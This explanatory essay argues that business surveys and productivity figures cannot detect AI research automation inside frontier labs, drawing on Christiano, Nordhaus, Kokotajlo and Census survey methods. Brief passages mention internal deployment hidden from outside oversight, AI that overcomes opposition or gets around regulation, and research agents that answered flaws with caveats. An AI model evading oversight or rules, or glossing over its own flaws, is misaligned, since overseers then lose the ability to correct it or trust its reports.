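# Why economy-wide adoption statistics cannot detect capability gains inside frontier AI labs

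## What do adoption statistics measure, and what happens inside a frontier lab?

Adoption statistics for artificial intelligence (AI) measure how many people and firms use AI, how heavily they use it, what they pay for it and how much more they produce with its help. Statistical agencies, pollsters and AI companies publish them. The spread of AI through the economy is a different thing to measure from the progress of AI itself, because the companies that build the most capable models also use them for their own research, often before customers can buy them. Commentators nonetheless often use adoption statistics to judge how fast AI is advancing.

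A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use it. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. AI systems managed this roughly 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they had nearly solved the test. Their capability would have risen just as much if no business had bought a subscription during that time.

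Adoption is the decision to use AI, and the adoption rate is the share of firms or people who say they use it at all. An accounting firm that drafts its letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that hands half of its bookkeeping to AI. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads through the economy, both in number of users and in depth of use. AI has diffused quite far among software developers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. That figure gives some information about depth because it counts daily use rather than any use.

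The remaining two terms concern the labs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. For example, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to company documentation cited by Pistillo (2025) in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Internal deployment may be temporary, as it was with GPT-4, or permanent. The users can include a lab's lawyers and personnel department as well as its scientists.

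AI research automation is a narrower term, meaning the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each attempt's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

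### From a new model to the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention (new AI methods that improve what AI can do) from innovation (products and applications that people and businesses can use), and both from adoption and diffusion. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits and that a technology makes its impact only once it has diffused. Narayanan's slide deck of the same title gives an example of each stage. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with it, and extreme personalisation comes later, once people have adapted to the technology.

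This scheme needs one more stage for frontier labs, because a lab can use a model before releasing it as a product. The chain then has five steps: (1) the lab trains a model that can do something earlier models could not, (2) its staff use the model in-house, (3) the lab releases it, (4) other firms adopt it, and (5) output per hour of work changes in those firms and, if there are enough of them, in the whole country.

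Arguments about AI's progress often cite four kinds of statistic. In business surveys, statistical agencies or polling firms ask a sample of companies whether they use AI. Usage counts are numbers of users, visits or requests for a product. Sales are what customers pay for access. Productivity is the output of an economy or industry divided by the hours worked to produce it. Each statistic measures a particular part of the chain from AI development to economic output.

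| Step | What happens | Statistic that attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lab trains a model with a new capability | None |
| 2 | The lab's staff use it in-house | None |
| 3 | The lab releases it | Usage counts, sales |
| 4 | Firms adopt it | Business surveys, usage counts, sales |
| 5 | Output per hour changes | Productivity data |

The two rows are empty because no statistic measures the new capability or how the lab's staff use it. A lab is a firm too, so its payroll and survey answers do end up somewhere in the national totals. Kwon and Casper, who write about regulation, explain why the more specific information is missing. When a company releases a system, outsiders learn about it from users, independent researchers, the press and competitors. Purely internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. Statisticians are in much the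 same position as regulators. Labs do disclose a fair amount, and much of what follows on the work of AI research comes from what they have published, but a company's own report is not a regular series that an agency collects using fixed definitions.

The second step also differs from ordinary early access to a product. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with versions of a model that have fewer safeguards and far more access than the versions customers get. An in-house system may be able to read the lab's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. So even when the lab and its customers use the same underlying model, the lab may get more out of it.

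The chain can also run backwards. A lab that uses its current model to build the next one goes from the second step back to the first, without having to pass through the other three. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment for this reason, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". How much this loop matters depends on how much of the research AI can do.

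### What AI research consists of

Much of the work inside a frontier lab is fairly ordinary. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea). Chan and colleagues divide it into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (mostly writing code and assembling data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI does much more of the work in some of these activities than in others.

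People are still better than AI at choosing research ideas. This involves guessing which change to the training method will help or why a model fails at some task, then deciding which ideas deserve the computing power. AI can do some of this: Chan and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic also tested various Claude models on 129 moments from real working sessions at which a researcher had set off on a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview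 won 64%. However, Anthropic had deliberately selected moments at which the human choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The first comparison is therefore decent evidence that the models are improving, but rather poor evidence that they match a good researcher.

Code is the opposite case. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. Engineers still supply the goal, but for many problems they no longer have to supply the method. Once, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed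 a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would ordinarily have taken two to three days.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but for a large training run it means spreading the job over many machines, watching for signs of failure and stepping in when something goes wrong. There was little evidence on how well AI could help with this when Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026. By August, agents at OpenAI were doing noticeably more monitoring of runs than in January, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). AI can also run the whole cycle of trying, timing and trying again when the goal of an experiment is fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about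 three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they are useful for comparing the models with each other and with a human on the same task, but they do not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

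To analyse results, AI systems draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust.

A list of four activities is coarse, and official job descriptions are no more detailed. O*NET, the database economists usually consult to see which tasks AI might take over, covers about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Its nearest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could mean almost anything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, offers a replacement in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper lists more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0, where AI adds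 nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The group acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research now, and future systems might make progress in very different ways. OpenAI has already sorted the output of its own coding agents by these phases. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

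Tests from outside the labs give a similar picture. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new results on public models and the abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well for code and mathematics, where success is easy to verify. It works much less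 well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

AI now does most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments, but it makes few of the decisions. OpenAI calls this stage a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. At the time, its research organisation was running about three working days of agent effort for every human working day. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

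### The question

Suppose that a lab's models take over more and more of this work, and that the lab improves its models twice as fast as a result. A METR study from November 2026, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted, found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by about that factor. Both changes would occur in the first two steps of the chain. Could the adoption rate, usage counts, sales figures and output per hour stay just as they would have been without them? If so, for how long, given that labs earn money by selling access to models and have good reason to release a better one eventually?

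Whether any lab has doubled its pace is a separate question. Even a reader who strongly doubts it may want to know whether a business survey would detect it if it happened.

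## Does slow adoption count as evidence against fast progress?

If business surveys could detect a lab doubling its pace, then a survey with nothing unusual in it would be a reason to think that no lab had done so. Applied to the labs' own research, the argument looks like this:

1. If AI were automating AI research, economic data would show it.
2. Economic data do not show it.
3. So AI is not automating AI research.

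The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute that the national figures look ordinary. In the spring of 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson noted that GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Thompson was writing about AI's effects on work and did not use the figures to judge what happens inside labs.

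The claim that economic data would show automated research is much harder to accept, because it depends on several conditions. Automation has to make the lab progress faster, the lab has to release the better models, customers have to produce more with them, and the gain has to be large enough to stand out in national figures, all before anyone collects the data. If any condition fails, the figures stay flat while AI takes over the research.

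The best-known versions of this reasoning are about forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo listed several in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). One was that transformative AI must be at least five years away, since otherwise AI would already have massive economic applications. Another was that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world output growing by 8% a year by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Because this definition doesn't require that people actually use the software, a model available only to a lab's own staff could meet it without any change in world output.

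### Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff in terms of world output. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Christiano's criterion is that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19%, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve rapid growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved the word "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

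Christiano expects takeoff to be slow in this sense because very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. In a passage quoted in *heretical thoughts on ai*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he guesses that the earlier systems might produce 50% growth and the later ones 100%, with years between them. If he is right, people would get some warning from growth figures.

The amount of warning depends on how fast AI's output grows. The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and, for simplicity, human output stays at 100.

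| Years before the one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 100.4 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

In the four years before the one-year doubling begins, total output rises from 101.2 to 200. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would easily make up the difference, so this economy meets Christiano's criterion. But five years before the one-year doubling, AI adds less than one percentage point to growth, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. Total output would have risen by 12.5% plus ordinary growth over the previous four years, so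 the economy would fail the criterion.

Christiano's model also starts from what AI produces for the economy. Any time a lab spends using an AI system in-house before selling it adds to the delay. So even on Christiano's view, flat figures today are consistent with a takeoff that begins in a few years, and they provide very little evidence about which systems the labs already have.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

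The economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He uses "singularity" for the idea that progress in computing and AI will cross some boundary after which economic growth increases sharply. The tests should let economists keep "a running scoreboard" of whether the economy is accelerating, stagnating or growing steadily.

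The effect of cheaper computing on economic growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose computing gets cheaper very quickly. If the elasticity is above one, spending shifts towards computing and the economy starts to grow more like the computing industry. If it is below one, spending shifts towards whatever is still expensive, such as labour, energy or housing, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth. Nordhaus checked this for consumers, using American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 onwards. On the whole, spending rose faster in the categories whose prices rose faster, which implies an elasticity below one.

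The remaining tests concern production. In one simulation, Nordhaus assumes that technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, that the supply of labour is constant, and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant, because capital slowly replaces labour. An economy on that path should have accelerating productivity growth and a capital share of income rising towards 100%. But productivity growth was slowing, as *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, notes. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson counts six predictions, four of which have the wrong sign in the data. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, which means not before 2100 according to the forum summary.

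This is good evidence about the American economy of the time but rather poor evidence about technical progress. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2014. He sets out to explain why economic growth did not take off even though computers improved enormously for seven decades. He states outright that fast progress in computing does not necessarily imply anything about growth in the whole economy.

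The tests also concern machines that replace labour in producing ordinary goods. Machines that speed up research would work through a different mechanism, in which knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. The paper discusses models of this mechanism only briefly, and reports that economists have not taken their prediction of unbounded growth seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated. The lack of acceleration is a fair reason to doubt that this process has been under way across the economy for decades, but a much weaker reason to doubt that something similar began recently in a few companies.

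### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argued in his 2020 essay that forecasters put too much weight on world output. He wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could well come before growth accelerates.

Faster economic growth would be an effect of better AI, so it must lag behind the capabilities that cause it. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel consumption from the global temperature. The point of no return would also be an effect of better AI, but perhaps of different capabilities and after a different delay. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar.

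He then lists ways the delays could differ. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be useful to a political faction but could not replace millions of workers. Speeding up the world economy may also require new products, robots and factories, which take years. Two more scenarios bear directly on the labs. Rival powers might hoard their technology, so that most of the best AI research is not for sale. Or tools for research and development might improve so fast that several better generations exist by the time one has raised growth. Kokotajlo later added a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the slow-takeoff view, that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules.

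*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that regulations that keep AI from changing how people build houses or practise medicine probably would not stop anyone from using it for AI safety work or AI research in general. One commenter asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists; GDP did not, but some narrower measure might have.

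Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output accelerated sharply only around 1850. The best reply in the comments is that growth was already unusual by 1700. A rate of 0.14% a year, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times, whereas typical estimates are nearer 50. The commenter also preferred data for individual countries, where the change is easier to see. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but maintained that the decisive events had happened before even a careful observer could have been sure of the trend.

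He also criticizes Christiano's criterion with two imagined cases. In the first, companies take several years to deploy new AI, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the criterion, even though everyone saw the technology coming. In the second, a government quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes all opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Under the criterion, this is a slow takeoff.

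One good objection is that GDP is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answers that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, but this will not satisfy anyone who needs a number. Another is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably also cause a point of no return. He is more receptive to replacing GDP with the valuation of AI companies, which he calls a significantly better proxy.

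Christiano's reply seems to be the strongest answer to the argument from lags. Kokotajlo reports it in a later review included in the LessWrong version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano argues that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies will be able to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. They disagree about how long customers take to make good use of a new model compared with how long labs take to build the next one, which people can in principle observe.

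Kokotajlo doesn't claim that the point of no return must come before faster growth. It could come at the same time or years later. The argument about lags applies even if there is no such point, because automated AI research is also an effect of better AI. It probably has a shorter lag than economic growth, since a lab can use a model for research without finding customers.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

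In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". A better model does not remove limits on deployment such as regulation, habits and the structure of organisations. People who cite flat adoption statistics against fast AI progress sometimes appeal to *AI as Normal Technology*, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that argument.

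When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some readers and they became more sympathetic to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these readers might have misunderstood it. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Flat productivity figures do support their claim about AI's effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer those figures as a measure of what models can do.

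Their distinction has an exception for misuse. In the newsletter essay that discusses Thompson, they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Some effects can even come before a release. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

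The two do have a view about self-improving AI in the labs, but they defend it on grounds other than slow adoption. In the 2025 guide, they held that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating loop. They also held that it would not lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design does not remove the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying it. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

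By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had listed measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement as the first topic for a new research organisation, which they announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They say they take automated AI research seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want to test those forecasts and get early warning. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

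*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. Although the agents did all the engineering without help, the graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

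Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When AI reviewers found flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers is a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and labs have released stronger models since. Still, this is the right kind of evidence, because the result could have been different if agents had been able to run whole research projects. It counts against full automation, at least by the models of mid-2026, but much less against partial automation, since an agent that does all the engineering could speed up a lab considerably while people choose the research questions.

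Sceptics of an intelligence explosion can also make their case without adoption statistics. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues from data on AI progress that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress even without an explosion.

### How far flat data should move a belief

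A likelihood ratio measures how strongly flat adoption statistics count for or against fast progress. It is the probability of seeing those statistics if progress is fast, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is not. A ratio of one means the statistics should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose that someone gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that AI is automating AI research. Suppose also that economic data would stay flat with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.99 if it is false. These numbers are only illustrative, but 0.95 is not an outlandish choice for a change that begins inside a few companies with a small weight in the economy. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing flat data is

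(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.285 / 0.978 ≈ 0.29.

So the belief falls from 30% to about 29%. Flat data are evidence against automated research, but someone who already believed in it can remain almost as confident. For the belief to halve to 15%, the probability of flat data under automation would have to be about 0.41. If that probability were 0.1, the belief would fall to about 4%.

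Quarterly reports are not independent pieces of evidence, which limits how much waiting for more data helps. If the figures miss the labs in one quarter because the labs are small or hold back their best models, they will probably miss the labs in the next quarter for the same reason. Ten flat quarters would lower the belief to about 22% if the reports were independent, so the actual drop should be smaller.

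A sudden rise in productivity would be more informative. On the same numbers, its probability is 0.05 if AI is automating research and 0.01 if it is not. This ratio of five would raise the belief that AI is automating research from 30% to about 68%. The size of that increase depends on the 0.01. Productivity could also rise because more firms learn to use existing models, and the more likely that is, the weaker a rise is as evidence about the labs.

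Flat data would count heavily against automated research only if several things were true. The automation would need to have lasted long enough, and sped up progress enough, to matter. Labs would have to sell their better models promptly. That is plausible, since they need the revenue, but they also have other priorities. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, quotes a report that Noam Brown of OpenAI described AI's ability to do AI research as the company's top priority, above making models that sell. Customers would then have to use the new models to produce more output in the months or years before much better ones exist, as Christiano expects them to, and the gain would have to be large compared with the whole economy.

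People who, like Christiano, expect better AI to reach the economy quickly should take flat adoption data fairly seriously as evidence about the labs. Those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that diffusion takes decades should give it much less weight, because they would expect the figures to stay flat for a long time whether or not the labs were making fast progress. Someone who believes the economy absorbs AI very slowly cannot consistently claim that any great advance in AI would already show up in economic data.

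Slow adoption would be evidence against fast progress if labs could improve their models only by learning from what customers do with them, because it would then hold back the research itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* with the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and others, points out that the two make different assumptions about where progress comes from. In *AI 2027*, a lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while in *AI as Normal Technology*, research and real-world use feed into each other. Labs seem unlikely to need customer use to improve at code and mathematics, because they can generate problems and check the answers in-house. They more plausibly need it for open-ended work.

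## Why do business surveys barely register the companies that build frontier AI?

A business survey provides evidence about frontier AI labs only if its results would change when a lab automates its research. The main American survey of AI use is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. Automating a lab's research would change this survey's results too little to appear in the published figures.

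The survey measures adoption fairly well. The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their forecasts have been good. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that figure. Ordinary firms could not have known which models the labs would have in-house by then. Their accuracy therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the adoption rate depends more on firms' own plans than on the latest model.

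### How the Census Bureau produces the adoption rate

*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the Census Bureau selects and contacts businesses. Each year the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses from nearly all employers outside farming. It groups employers by sector and state and takes the same percentage from each group. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each sampled business every twelve weeks for a year.

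Answering is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, or around 10%, responded between November 2025 and February 2026. The average response rate was about 16% in the winter of 2023–24.

The bureau gives each respondent a weight, which starts as the number of businesses it represents in the sample design. Because some kinds of business answer less often than others, the bureau then scales up the weight to cover businesses that did not answer, first by state and size class, then by sector and size class. There are only three size classes, and the largest contains every business with 20 or more employees, so a lab with thousands of staff is in the same class as a restaurant with 25. The published adoption rate is the total weight of the businesses that answered yes, divided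 by the total weight of all that answered the question, including those that chose "do not know".

Many of the bureau's surveys give large firms a higher chance of selection because a few of them account for so much of the economy. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that this survey does not. They also explain that the bureau sends one form to each company, rather than to each of its sites, because large companies said they were unwilling to provide a contact for every location. Google DeepMind would therefore not get its own form. Its parent company, Alphabet, would answer once for search, advertising, cloud computing and AI research together.

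Companies like Alphabet can also be missing from the sector figures, where readers would look for them first. To avoid double counting, the bureau leaves businesses that operate in more than one sector out of the sector rates, though it includes them in the national rate. The rate for the Information sector, which covers software, publishing and telecommunications, could therefore exclude some of the companies that build the most capable models.

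The person who fills in the form may not know the answers, either. When the bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. This matters little for a shop or a law firm, but a lab's finance department may have only a vague idea of what its research models do.

### What the wording does to the rate

Until October 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". In November it replaced this phrase with "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, mainly because firms that already used AI for marketing or administration could now answer yes.

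The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order from President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). The developer Simon Willison compares all three versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The new version describes SI as the technology formerly known as AI and lists more examples.

| Collection period | What the question covers | National rate, start to end |
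|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% to about 10% |
| November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% to 25.0% so far |

The 2026 rates come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the Census results up to 1 November. One change of phrase added about as much to the adoption rate as the following eleven months of real adoption. The latest rewording seems to have had much less effect on the share answering yes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share who don't know has risen to 13.9%, although nobody has established that the rewording is the reason. The bureau includes these answers in the denominator, and if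 it left them out, a rate of 25% would become about 29%.

AI use varies considerably by firm size and sector. Willison averaged the last six surveys before the name change and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine employees and 23.3% of those with fewer than five. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 39.7% in Information (the highest of any sector), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail as of early May 2026.

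The St. Louis Fed economists estimated how high the American rate would be if the question were closer to the European one. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in which firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any purpose. Only about 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production. Across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The economists applied this relationship to the American production rate of early 2025, about 7%, and predicted a rate of 34% for any purpose.

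When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the result was 17%, half of what the economists had predicted. If they had started from the October 2025 figure of 10%, they would have predicted 45%, even further off. Part of the reason may be that people recall more uses when they see a list of eight specific technologies than when they answer a general question. Firm size seems to explain little. Eurostat's survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the American data makes no major difference.

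Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), writing for the Atlanta Fed, put the share of American firms using AI at 78%. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the gap between such surveys and the Census figure to weighting. Readers could therefore have found competent researchers reporting rates of 10%, 17% and 78% for the same country within about half a year.

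People nevertheless draw conclusions from movements of a point or two. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on Census data, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for the largest firms had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Rates under the later, broader question are not comparable with these, but they rose for large firms from about 30% in February 2026 to 40% in October, so the downturn evidently did not last.

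### Five labs among six million firms

The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so five labs make up about 0.00008% of them. If all five went from not using AI to using it, the true national adoption rate would rise by 0.00008 percentage points, which is far too small to see in a rate the bureau publishes to one decimal place.

In practice the labs would usually not be in the survey at all. With 1.2 million businesses in the sample, a firm has about one chance in five of selection in a given year. Only a sixth of the sample gets a form in any two-week period, and about a tenth of those answer. Assuming that labs respond as often as other firms, the expected number of labs among the respondents is

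5 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60.

On average, then, one lab would appear in every sixty surveys, or less than once every two years. Its answer would count for around 300 firms, since each survey has about 20,000 respondents representing six million. A lab that switched from no to yes would move the published rate by about 0.005 percentage points. Random variation in which firms respond has a far larger effect, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 points even if we treat the respondents as a simple random sample. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts the standard errors for individual sectors at 1 to 3 points.

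Weighting firms by employment gives the labs more influence on the measured adoption rate, and it also raises that rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. American firms employ roughly 130 million people, so a lab that starts to use AI adds about 0.008 percentage points to the weighted rate for every 10,000 people it employs. If the five labs have 50,000 American employees between them, they can add about 0.04 points in total. Including their parent companies, and generously assuming half a million employees, raises this to about 0.4 points, which would be visible in the published rate.

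But the labs would not move the rate even then, because they already answer yes. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 months before its public release in March 2023, so the company could truthfully have said yes when the bureau first asked about AI that September. It could give the same answer today, or once a model did all of its research. A survey of only the five labs would show 100% adoption each time if they all responded.

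Survey answers that stay the same as capabilities improve seem a more serious limitation than the small number of labs. A statistician can correct for a small group by sampling it more heavily or publishing a separate figure for it, but neither method can detect a change if the labs keep giving the same answers.

The broader wording of November 2025 clearly includes a lab's own research. Under the older wording, a company that used a model only to plan experiments might have wondered whether that was "producing goods or services". The change makes no difference to a lab that was already answering yes.

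### How the surveys measure depth of use

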